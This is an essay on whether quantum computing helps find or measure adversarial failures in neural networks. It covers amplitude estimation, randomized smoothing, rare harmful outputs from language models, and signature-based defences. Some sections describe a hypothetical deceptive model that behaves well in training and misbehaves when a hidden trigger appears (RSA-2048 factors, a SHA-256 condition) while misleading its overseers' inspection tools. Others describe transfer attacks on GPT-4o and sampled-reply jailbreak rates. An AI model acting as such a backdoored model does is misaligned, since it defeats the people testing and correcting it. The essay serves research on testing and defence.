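In principle, a quantum computer can measure a network's failure rate with roughly the square root of the number of evaluations that random sampling needs. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million random samples or about 65,000 quantum queries. On the error-corrected machine described earlier, those queries would still take much longer than the random samples. Researchers have only simulated such measurements, and only on very small problems. Classical methods for estimating rare failures also need far fewer samples than random sampling does.

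### Turning a probability into an angle

Brassard and colleagues introduced the method, amplitude estimation, in the same paper as amplitude amplification. It uses two circuits. One prepares a superposition of inputs in which each input's squared amplitude equals its probability in ordinary testing. The other, the oracle, marks the inputs on which the network fails, and the probabilities of those inputs add up to the failure rate, a.

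In the arrow picture of Grover's algorithm, each round turns the arrow by 2θ, where sin²θ is the failure rate a. A search stops the arrow near the vertical, whereas amplitude estimation measures how fast it turns. The arrow turns faster when failures are more common, so its speed gives θ and therefore a.

To measure the speed, the computer adds t counting qubits, which hold a superposition of the numbers from 0 to T − 1, where T = 2ᵗ. The first counting qubit switches one Grover round on or off, the next switches two rounds, the next four, and so on. The superposition then pairs each number with the arrow's direction after that many rounds. Those directions repeat at regular intervals, and a quantum Fourier transform finds the interval. Measuring the counting qubits gives a whole number y, and the estimate of a is sin²(πy/T).

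In the three-qubit example, one input in eight fails, so a is 0.125. With four counting qubits, T is 16, and the most likely estimate is 0.146, which the computer returns about 92% of the time. That is about 1.2 failing inputs out of eight, which rounds to the correct answer of one. The measurement takes 15 rounds, so a tester with eight inputs would do better to try them all.

Quantum counting is amplitude estimation with equal starting amplitudes. It multiplies the estimated failure rate by N, the number of candidates, to get the number that fail. If sixteen combinations fail in the twenty-pixel problem, 65,536 queries give the exact count with a probability of at least 81%, whereas testing every combination takes 1,048,576 runs. Counting failures exactly is much harder than finding one, which takes about 580 rounds even when the searcher doesn't know how many exist.

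### One failure in a million

Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing*, restate the error limit that Brassard and colleagues proved. With probability at least 8/π², or about 81%, the estimate differs from a by at most

2π√(a(1 − a))/T + π²/T².

For large T the second term is negligible, so doubling the number of queries halves the error. The typical error of n random samples is √(a(1 − a)/n), so halving it takes four times as many samples. To reach an error of e, the number of classical samples needed is therefore proportional to 1/e², while the number of quantum queries is proportional to 1/e.

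Suppose a network fails once in a million inputs. A classical tester who runs 100 million random inputs sees about 100 failures, give or take 10, and so comes within 10% of the true rate about two-thirds of the time. A quantum tester with 16 counting qubits uses 65,536 queries, and the formula gives 81% confidence that the estimate is within 9.8% of the true rate. Random sampling needs about 170 million inputs to match that confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 720,000 quantum queries, using the median of eleven estimates, or about 660 million random inputs.

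The small digit classifier takes 17 seconds per round on the error-corrected machine, so 65,536 queries would take about 13 days. Under the same assumptions, one processor core would run 170 million inputs through the classifier in about an hour and a half. At 10% precision, the quantum method is faster than that core only if failures are rarer than about one in 35 billion, and the measurement would then take more than six years.

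### Certifying a prediction by averaging over noise

A failure rate is especially useful in randomized smoothing, a defence that takes the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of an input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the method in 2019. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes its guarantee as a radius within which the prediction stays the same.

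If there are two classes, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the same answer with probability at least p, then no change to the image shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one and the majority answer stays the same.

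The defender never knows p exactly and has to use a lower bound that p almost certainly exceeds. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all the noisy copies get the same answer. With 1,000 copies, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.91. The network may be equally robust in both cases, but the defender has to run it 100 times as many times to prove the larger radius and repeat the work for every image.

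Amplitude estimation could reduce this work. Five separate estimates, each using nine counting qubits, would take about 2,600 queries. If all five came out at exactly 1, they would support a slightly larger radius than the 100,000 copies do. This assumes the computer can load the bell-curve noise exactly, which it can't do with a finite number of qubits.

### Quantum versions of smoothing

Sahdev and Kumar's QuAdRo, the earliest of the three quantum versions discussed here, combines Grover rounds with phase estimation, the procedure that measures the arrow's speed. It reduces the number of queries from order 1/e² to order 1/e. *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise* (2023) objects that phase estimation is not feasible on today's noisy hardware.

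Wollschläger and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A computer has to replace the smooth bell curve with a finite set of noise values, and the network's average over those values may be higher than its average over the true curve. Sahdev and Kumar's estimate is a safe lower limit for the first average, but not necessarily for the second, which the guarantee requires. A certificate based on their estimate could therefore be wrong even on a perfect quantum computer.

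Wollschläger and colleagues avoid the problem by using noise that is discrete from the start. Each bit of the input flips independently, with one probability for 0s and another for 1s. The noise circuit needs only a couple of one-qubit rotations per bit to create a superposition of all the noisy copies with exactly the right probabilities. The certificate then gives the number of 0s and the number of 1s that an attacker can flip without changing the smoothed answer.

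They tested the method on three tasks:

- For handwritten digits, the network had to tell fours from other digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. Noise could flip 17 chosen pixels, each with probability 0.3, which gives 131,072 noisy versions of each of 50 images.
- For graphs with six nodes, the network had to detect four nodes that all connect to one another. Noise could add connections but not remove them.
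- For film reviews, the network had to tell positive from negative. Noise removed each neutral word with probability 0.2, and the 600 reviews had eight to ten such words each.

With seven counting qubits, the certificates for the digits came close to the exact ones. From how quickly the error fell, Wollschläger and colleagues estimated that a classical sampler needs about N^1.92 samples to match N quantum queries on the digits and N^1.78 on the graphs, slightly less than the N² that theory predicts. But on the digits, the quantum method's error was still larger than the classical method's at the sizes they tested. They also expect classical smoothing to do worse on data with more dimensions. This seems mistaken, because the error of random sampling depends on the number of samples and the failure rate, not on the number of pixels.

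Wollschläger and colleagues ran these experiments in simulation, without running any of the networks as a quantum circuit. They gave the simulator an operation that reproduced the network's answer for every noisy copy. Building that operation requires the answers in advance, so the experiment tests the estimation method but saves no runs of the network. They also assume that a quantum query takes about as long as a classical evaluation. By the earlier timing estimates, it takes about 515,000 times as long, which eliminates the saving at every size they tested.

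In *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*, Franco, Kempkes and colleagues (2024) applied QuAdRo to data that change over time. They turned each recording in GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, into ten bits that describe the shape of the curve. A disturbance flips a bit if it is large enough to move part of the curve into another category. Their noise is therefore more likely to produce copies with a small Hamming distance from the original, which is the number of bits that differ.

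Preparing that noise exactly with a standard method took 2,045 gates for ten bits. Franco and colleagues found a circuit with 43 gates, but it needs ten extra qubits and gives somewhat too much probability to distant copies. The whole simulation used 22 qubits for GunPoint and nine for a smaller dataset of iris flowers. Each GunPoint recording took about 21 minutes to process on a server with 128 processor cores.

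The oracle in the experiment was a small quantum neural network, so the results provide little evidence about how much computation it would take to test a classical one. The reported gain also depends on counting shots rather than oracle calls, where a shot is one run of the circuit followed by a measurement. On the iris data, QuAdRo reached high certified accuracy with fewer than 50 shots, compared with 144 for ordinary smoothing. On GunPoint, it used 20, 50 and 120 shots where ordinary smoothing used 50, 100 and 500, a reduction by a factor of two to about four. But one shot can contain many Grover rounds, each of which calls the oracle. If a test used 50 shots at each of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rounds, it would make 3,150 oracle calls, more than the 2,500 classical samples that a quadratic speedup is supposed to replace.

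### Rare failures in language models

Amplitude estimation suits a chatbot in one respect, because the tester wants to average over the random word choices that get in the way of a search. The tester fixes a prompt and puts the random numbers that determine the reply in superposition, and the oracle marks those that lead to a harmful reply. The circuit would have to generate the whole reply, word by word, and run the program that judges whether it is harmful.

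Classical methods now go well beyond plain sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a small language model picks a particular next token when the prompt consists of random tokens. They chose tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, established the true rates with about four billion runs, and allowed each method 65,536 runs. With the same number of queries, as in the quantum example above, amplitude estimation would come within 3% of a rate of 10⁻⁵ and within 10% of 10⁻⁶, but at 10⁻⁹ its error could be as large as five times the rate.

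The most successful methods used importance sampling, in which the tester draws prompts that are more likely to produce the rare token and then corrects for the bias. If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely in the biased sample as in the original distribution, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose the biased distribution. Another of their methods splits the model's internal values into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them across prompts, so that 65,536 real samples yield over four billion artificial ones. This classical method also offers a quadratic gain, but only if the two parts are independent, and it did worse than importance sampling.

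These estimates can be very inaccurate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method gave estimates that were too high. Their method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a rate of one in a billion is the product of nine rates of one in ten, each of which a tester can measure with a modest number of samples. Splitting requires a score that shows which samples are closer to a failure, whereas amplitude estimation needs only yes-or-no answers. The error limit of amplitude estimation also holds regardless of the network's internal structure.

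Other researchers have applied importance sampling to whole replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal values to make it less safe, sampled its replies, and corrected for the change. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjusted the model's weights instead, and tested events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. In the setting easiest to verify, estimating probabilities below 10⁻⁷ took on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, even counting the weight adjustment. On the smaller model, 95% of these estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

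That accuracy is far from 10%, but a developer often needs to know only whether a failure happens once in a million replies or once in a billion. For a rate of one in a million, the gain is of the same order as the quantum method's saving in queries, and it needs only ordinary hardware. A quantum computer could use importance sampling too, but amplitude estimation would then help less. If a biased sampler raised the failure rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, and every failure had the same correction, 10% precision would take about 10,000 classical samples or about 630 quantum queries. The quantum saving would fall from a factor of about 1,500 to 16.

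Some rates are easy to estimate even when no search could find a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but we can estimate the probability of that output as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating outputs as random. Amplitude estimation would need about 2¹²⁸ queries, because it relies only on running the function.

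### What a rate tells a defender

A single failing input proves that a network can fail, but not how often it will. A developer who knows the failure rate can estimate how many failures to expect in use. If one reply in a million is harmful, a service that answers a million requests a day produces about one harmful reply a day, and a service that answers a billion produces about a thousand. The developer can also check whether retraining reduced the rate or only removed the failure that testers found.

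Measuring failure rates can reveal differences between models that running only a few tests would miss. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to several models. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests and Qwen with 63.9%.

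However, a failure rate applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. In the simplified colour-image example from earlier, random changes fool the network about once in 10¹⁷⁶ tries. No quantum or classical sampler could distinguish that rate from zero, yet an attacker who follows the gradient finds a failure almost immediately. Angell and colleagues found that even without an attacker, harmless rephrasing of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu accordingly call their estimates diagnostic evidence and say they are not certified limits on harmful behaviour under arbitrary prompts.

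Randomized smoothing can turn a rate measured under random noise into a guarantee against attackers because the defender deploys the network's average output over that noise. An attacker can choose the image but not the noise the defender adds afterwards, and a small change to the image can shift the average only slightly.

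## Are there adversarial inputs that only a quantum computer could find?

In principle, there are adversarial inputs that only a quantum computer could find, but only for networks of a special kind. If a network fails only when its input contains the answer to a problem such as factoring a very large number, a large quantum computer could produce a failing input within days. The best known classical methods would need hundreds of millions of years on a million processor cores. Theorists have described such networks, but nobody appears to have found one among ordinarily trained networks.

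The speedup comes from Shor's algorithm, which exploits a known mathematical structure. The √N limit on black-box search therefore doesn't apply to it.

### How Shor's algorithm finds factors

Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known classical method recovers them quickly from their product. In 2020, a team factored an 829-bit number using about 2,700 core-years. By the standard running-time formula for their method, a 2,048-bit number would take roughly 200 billion times as long. Grover's algorithm does not help, because each factor has about 1,024 bits and searching the candidates would take more than 2⁵⁰⁰ rounds.

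Shor's algorithm turns factoring into the search for a repeating interval, or period. To factor 33, the user picks another number, such as 5, and divides its successive powers by 33. The remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 10. Halfway through the period, 5⁵ leaves a remainder of 23. Since 23² leaves a remainder of 1, 23² − 1 = 22 × 24 must be a multiple of 33. The factors of 33 are 11, the largest number that divides both 22 and 33, and 3, the largest that divides both 24 and 33. Some starting numbers give an odd period or a useless halfway value, in which case the user picks another.

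For a 2,048-bit number N, the period is usually too long to find by listing remainders. The quantum computer instead puts the exponents e in superposition and calculates the remainder of gᵉ for all of them, where g is the starting number. A quantum Fourier transform then reveals the period, as it does in amplitude estimation. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) breaks the calculation into a series of multiplications, each switched on or off by one qubit of the exponent. These multiplications account for most of the computation.

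The algorithm also solves the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given g and h = gˣ. The function gᵃh⁻ᵇ keeps the same value when a increases by x and b increases by 1, so (x, 1) is a period of the function. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a version of this problem that uses points on a curve instead of ordinary numbers.

### A model that waits for a factorisation

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment based on factoring, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops further. Suppose a model is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well during training to do something else afterwards. To tell when training is over, it could check its input for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published for a factoring contest. Nobody has published the factors, but somebody probably will one day. The model behaves badly whenever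 its input contains them and well otherwise.

Adversarial training would almost certainly never find this model's failure. Training can correct a failure only if it can produce an input that causes one, which here requires factoring RSA-2048. Gradients and confidence scores don't help an attacker approach the factors step by step, because two numbers whose product is very close to RSA-2048 may have almost no digits in common with the true factors.

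A tester with a large enough quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 and paste the factors into a prompt. Unlike the searches in earlier sections, this method doesn't run the network on the quantum computer. The tester therefore doesn't have to turn the model into a reversible circuit, and the model's size doesn't affect the running time. The method also works against an online service that accepts only ordinary text.

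However, the tester has to know which number to factor. RSA-2048 is an obvious guess because it is famous, but a model could use any other number. A tester with the weights might find the number by studying them. But then the tester could probably also find where the model stores the result of its check, overwrite that result, and see what the model does, all without a quantum computer. If the check is so scattered through the network that nobody can recognise it, the tester may not learn which number to factor. Factoring is most useful when the tester can identify the number but can't safely disable the check. It also produces an actual failing input, which is better evidence than the behaviour of an edited model.

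Christiano himself proposed making the adversary's job easier by having it describe a failing input rather than produce one. The description might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on inputs that fit the description. This avoids factoring, but the overseer can't test the estimate by running the model on a real example. It has to rely on tools for examining the model's internals, which a deceptive model might mislead.

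### A condition that Shor's algorithm can't meet

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that a model could use any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy as a trigger for misbehavior. Most of these conditions have no period for Shor's algorithm to find. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview about work at Redwood Research, gives the example of a model that misbehaves when the SHA-256 hash of its input starts with 80 zero bits.

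Only one input in 2⁸⁰ meets this condition, so Grover's algorithm needs about 860 billion rounds to find one. A SHA-256 circuit takes roughly 20,000 Toffoli gates, so at the gate speed assumed earlier the search would last about 90,000 years. Classical hardware is much faster. The world's Bitcoin miners together compute a similar hash about 10²¹ times per second, and at that rate 2⁸⁰ tries would take about 20 minutes.

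The example is supposed to describe failures that are too rare to find by brute force but common enough to occur in a large deployment. With 80 zero bits, they seem too rare to occur even there. A service that answered a billion requests a day would receive such an input by chance about once every three trillion years. With 40 zero bits, it would receive one about every three years, but a tester who knew the condition could find one within minutes on a single graphics card. Christiano's example doesn't have this problem, because the factors would reach the model through publication and not by chance.

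### A classifier that checks signatures

Hard mathematical problems can also protect a network. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) used digital signatures to show that, for at least some tasks, a classifier can be safe because its adversarial inputs exist but are too hard to find. The owner of a private key can compute a signature for any file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that file. Without the private key, producing a valid signature for a new file should take an impossibly long time.

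Their construction starts with an ordinary network that small changes can fool. In the new task, every image comes with a signature, which the classifier checks against the image. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the network's label. Otherwise, it returns a special symbol for tampering. Changing only the signature doesn't help an attacker, because the image is still the original one, so the attacker has to change the image and forge a signature for the new version.

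In the final version, every image has its own pair of keys, and the public key is attached to the image. An attacker could therefore try to replace the public key with their own. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues use an error-correcting code that spreads the public key over many more bits. Replacing it would then require changing more bits than the attacker is allowed to change, a limit called the perturbation budget.

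Garg and colleagues prove that no attacker limited to polynomial time can raise the new classifier's failure rate noticeably above α, the share of ordinary inputs that the original network mislabels. An attacker with unlimited time can do at least as much damage as before, and needs only enough budget to change both the image and the signature. Garg and colleagues also designed a classifier for tasks where it must always give an answer, such as reading traffic signs. It uses many copies of the signature so that the attacker can't change them all.

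The scheme protects the classifier by rejecting images that somebody altered after they were signed. It doesn't make the network inside the classifier better at recognising images. If a camera signs its photographs, the scheme can detect a later change to the file, but not a sticker that someone put on a traffic sign before the camera took the picture.

### Forging a signature with a quantum computer

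The proof's polynomial-time limit applies to classical attackers. Whether it also holds for quantum attackers depends on the signature scheme, and Shor's algorithm breaks RSA signatures. A toy version with N = 33 shows why.

1. The public key consists of N = 33 and the exponent 3. The private key is the exponent 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
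2. The original image has the fingerprint 4. Its owner signs it by calculating 4⁷, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The classifier checks that 16³ leaves a remainder of 4.
3. The attacker finds a change that fools the network, using a classical attack. The altered image has the fingerprint 5, so the old signature no longer fits.
4. The attacker factors 33 into 3 and 11 and calculates the private exponent 7 from them.
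5. The attacker then signs the altered image. 5⁷ leaves a remainder of 14, and 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, so the classifier accepts it.

In an elliptic-curve scheme, the private key is a discrete logarithm, which Shor's algorithm can also calculate. Someone who recovers the key can sign in its owner's place, as Clubic's *Le chiffrement qui protège les banques en ligne pourrait céder* explains for Bitcoin.

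If all the images used the same key, one run of Shor's algorithm would let the attacker forge any number of signatures. Giving each image its own key was meant to solve a different problem, but it also means that every new adversarial input requires another run. At five days per run, a single quantum computer would take about 16 months to find a hundred such inputs.

### Signatures that should survive

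The defender can restore the protection by switching to another signature scheme. The construction by Garg and colleagues works with any secure signature scheme, and you can build one from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hash functions are the usual candidates.

In the simplest hash-based scheme, the signer creates two secret random strings for each bit of the image's fingerprint and publishes their hashes. To sign the image, the signer reveals one string from each pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Changing the image changes some bits of its fingerprint, so an attacker needs secret strings that the signer hasn't revealed, and has only their hashes to work from. Reversing a 256-bit hash takes Grover's algorithm about 2¹²⁸ rounds, and nobody knows of a period that would let Shor's algorithm do it faster. Each key can safely sign only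 one file, which is enough here because the classifier's design uses each key only once.

Lattice-based signatures rely on problems such as finding a very short path between points of a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Researchers have searched for fast quantum algorithms for these problems and found none, but nobody has proved that none exist. NIST published standards for lattice-based and hash-based signatures in 2024. NIST also recommends phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030, according to Jacobs in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*.

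The new signatures are longer. An RSA-2048 signature is 256 bytes, while the smallest standard lattice-based signature is 2,420 bytes and the smallest standard hash-based one is 7,856. Both are still small compared with an ordinary photograph of several megabytes.

### How large a machine would factoring take?

*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which formalises the algorithm so that software can check proofs about it, lists about 6,200 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates for factoring a 2,048-bit number. At the 170 microseconds per gate assumed earlier, they would take about five days. With the same number of gates, Grover's algorithm could search only 30 pixels of the small digit classifier, a search that one processor core could do in about five hours.

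Most published estimates count physical qubits instead. In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million of them. By 2025, Gidney had reduced the estimate to fewer than a million without assuming better hardware. Both estimates assume the surface code on a flat grid and one error per thousand gates. The later design needs fewer qubits mainly because it does the arithmetic approximately, in small pieces, and stores idle qubits more densely.

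Estimates from 2026 are much lower, but they assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses error-correcting codes that need fewer physical qubits for each reliable qubit. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from the company Oratomic, uses atoms that the machine can move. The French company Alice & Bob uses "cat qubits", whose hardware suppresses one of the two main types of error.

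| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Surface code | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Surface code | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Denser codes | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Oratomic, March 2026 | Movable atoms | 26,000 | About seven months |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

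The seven-month figure comes from Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*. Oratomic's paper estimates a few days to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key and ten to a hundred times longer for RSA-2048.

The lower qubit counts don't necessarily make the machines easier to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others, compared with four on a flat grid, and that its codes haven't yet been extensively simulated and lack efficient programs for identifying errors. The paper describes half a million qubits on a flat grid as the better understood and probably more feasible option for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve keys.

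The Alice & Bob estimate depends on an even larger improvement in hardware. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* reports that it assumes a qubit can go 100 years without flipping between 0 and 1, more than a million times longer than the 44-minute average the company has achieved. But if a flip occurred about once an hour, the machine would need only about twice as many qubits, roughly 45,000. The work has not yet been peer reviewed.

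Large quantum computers may also need to be built from many linked modules. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, calculate that dividing half a million atomic qubits among modules would lengthen the factoring time by only 16% if the links supply 100,000 entangled qubit pairs per second.

No existing machine comes close to any of these designs. According to Oratomic's paper, the most advanced processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology have held 6,100 atomic qubits in place with lasers, but UA.News notes that their array is not a computer that could run such a calculation.

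### Do ordinary networks contain problems like this?

Theorists have proved that cryptography can hide inputs that make a network fail. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks with such hidden inputs, and the success of gradient attacks and Square Attack suggests that the failures of ordinary networks are usually easy to find.

Failures don't seem to be harder to find in larger networks, even though these networks have more room for complicated checks. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) attacked language models of different sizes by adding tokens to their input, chosen at random or with the help of gradients. Models trained only on clean data became little more robust as they grew. Adversarially trained models did improve with size, but this could mean that they had fewer failures, not that finding the remaining ones required solving a hard problem.

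The Redwood Research project also found failures that give clues to their location. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise when a story introduced an injury, and paid people to write passages it would miss. The writers could see the classifier's score as a continuous number, so they could tell whether an edit brought them closer to fooling it. A test for the factors of RSA-2048 need not show whether a guess is close.

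Theory offers some support too. Garg and colleagues cite a proof that attackers can find adversarial inputs in polynomial time if the parts of an input are statistically independent of each other and the attacker's budget limits how many parts can change. The proof doesn't cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels are closely related. Garg and colleagues leave open whether cryptographic hardness could protect a practical image classifier.

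All this shows that ordinary networks have failures that are easy to find. It can't rule out others, because the same attacks would miss a failure that can only be found by solving a hard problem. Exact solvers don't miss such failures, and Marro and Lombardi used one to show that classical attacks missed little. However, their largest networks had only about 80,000 weights. Multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers by the school method takes about a million one-bit products, so those networks were probably too small to check a factorisation of RSA-2048.

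The way training works is a better reason for doubt. Gradient descent adjusts weights according to their effect on the training examples. If no training example contains the factors of RSA-2048, a check for them never changes the model's answer during training, so training doesn't reinforce the check. This argument is weaker for a language model that was trained on text about RSA-2048 and can multiply large numbers with a calculator program. Such a model could carry out the check using general skills that training did reinforce, which is closer to the case Christiano had in mind.

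A quantum computer might have no special advantage even against a network whose failures are well hidden. Garg and colleagues prove that if computationally unlimited attackers can fool a classifier more often than polynomial-time attackers can, the classifier and its data can be used to generate logic puzzles that have solutions but are hard to solve. The proof assumes that typical inputs are easy to generate. But Shor's algorithm works by finding a period, and a hard puzzle need not contain one. Unless someone discovered other structure to exploit, a quantum attacker would have to rely on Grover's algorithm.

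## What would change for attackers, testers and defenders?

A fast quantum computer would help a developer who tests its own network more than an outsider who attacks it. The developer has the weights and can search the exact network that customers will use. An outsider attacking a closed service has to search a copy and hope that the result also fools the original. An auditor would also have to search a copy unless the developer handed over the weights.

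Suppose a quantum computer could run ResNet-50 as fast as a graphics card, at about 250,000 images per second. This assumption is extremely generous, since earlier estimates for one Grover round on that network ranged from five seconds to four years. In a day, the machine would complete about 11 billion rounds, enough to find a failure as rare as one in 2 × 10²⁰. A graphics card testing random changes for a day would find failures down to about one in 2 × 10¹⁰. Where failures are too rare for the graphics card to find and gradients don't help, the quantum computer's owner would have a real advantage.

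### Attacking a copy of a closed model

An outsider can't query a closed service in superposition, so the attacker uses a transfer attack. They search for an adversarial input on a surrogate, either an open model or a network trained on the service's replies, and then send that input to the real target.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks work in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, changed each colour value in 1,000 photographs by up to 16 steps out of 255, and tested the altered images on other networks. The table gives the share of images that each network got wrong.

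| Attack on the surrogate | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten gradient steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum, corrected by gradients at nearby points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |

Ten steps fool the surrogate twice as often as one step, but they fool every other network in the table less often. The extra steps probably exploit details that only the surrogate has. The correction in the last row favours changes that work across a neighbourhood of images, and these transfer much better. A quantum search would improve the attack on the surrogate, which already succeeds 99.6% of the time. The changes it finds might even transfer worse, because Grover's algorithm picks at random among all the surrogate's failures, including isolated ones that no other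 network shares.

An attacker could have the oracle mark only inputs that fool several surrogates at once. Classical attackers already combine models this way. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), images made against one of two open models fooled OpenAI's GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model, and images made against both fooled it 41% of the time.

Measured transfer rates depend heavily on the test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the usual set-up, with an undefended ResNet-50 and the same 16-step budget, can overestimate how well attacks transfer. Against defended targets, though, the usual tests seem to underestimate it. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 models. On CIFAR10, the best attack from an undefended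 surrogate raised the error rate of defended networks by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. More robust defended surrogates did not produce better attacks. An outsider therefore gains most from choosing the right kind of surrogate, and a quantum computer does not help with that choice.

Quantum computing could help an attacker without access to a model's weights more by breaking encryption than by speeding up the search for adversarial inputs. An attacker who recorded an encrypted transfer of the weights could later decrypt it with Shor's algorithm, if the sender had used a vulnerable key exchange method. The attacker could then use ordinary gradient attacks to find adversarial inputs.

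### The developer can search first

A developer can spend weeks searching for adversarial inputs before release. It can also build a version of the network that suits a quantum circuit, such as one with whole-number weights, and check every result on the original network.

Suppose a developer can run a million classical tests on a network, and an attacker who has stolen its weights can run a million Grover rounds on a quantum computer. The developer will probably find failures that are more common than one in a million, and can retrain the network to remove them. The attacker can find failures as rare as one in 1.6 trillion, so only the attacker could find those between the two rates. A developer with the same quantum computer could search for them first, but retraining may create new failures, so each new version would need another search.

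The dangerous period would be when attackers had fast quantum computers and developers didn't. That seems unlikely, because the first such machines will probably be large, expensive and rented out by a few companies. Google, for example, develops both quantum computers and AI models.

The developer would gain less from using quantum search during training. Sen proposes quantum optimisation for this purpose but acknowledges that many such ideas still need theoretical and experimental validation. Adversarial training needs a fresh adversarial input for every image on every pass through the data, so 50,000 images and 100 passes would require five million searches. Even if each search needed only one Grover round on the small digit classifier, at 17 seconds per round, the searches would take 2.7 years in total.

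### What an auditor would need

A regulator or outside auditor without the network's weights could train a substitute and search it for failures. They could easily check any failure they found by sending the input to the real service. An estimated failure rate would be much less useful, because amplitude estimation would measure how often the substitute fails, and the real network's rate could be very different.

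An auditor with the weights could do everything the developer can, but someone could then steal them from the auditor, so the developer might prefer to run the search itself and report the result. The auditor could check a reported failure in seconds. A report that the search found nothing is harder to check, though the auditor could at least test the developer's search on a copy of the model with a planted failure.

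Public disclosure, unlike confidential access for an auditor, also informs attackers. Fenaux and colleagues calculated the damage when a developer reveals only whether its network has been trained to resist attacks. The disclosure raised the error rate under attack by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset they studied, and made no difference in the other seven.

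### Does robustness have a key length?

Users of encryption can counter Grover's algorithm by doubling the length of their keys. This squares the number of rounds the algorithm needs to find a key, from about 2⁶⁴ for a 128-bit key to about 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit key, which restores the original security margin. In AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, the longer key requires 14 scrambling steps instead of 10, so the user does about 40% more work.

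To match this, the developer of a neural network would need a setting that turned a one-in-a-million failure into a one-in-a-trillion failure, and nobody knows of one. Larger images give the attacker more values to change, and larger networks aren't reliably more robust. Adversarial training makes failures rarer, but the developer can't choose by how much. Only someone who hides a failure in a network has something like a key length, which is the length of the trigger pattern.

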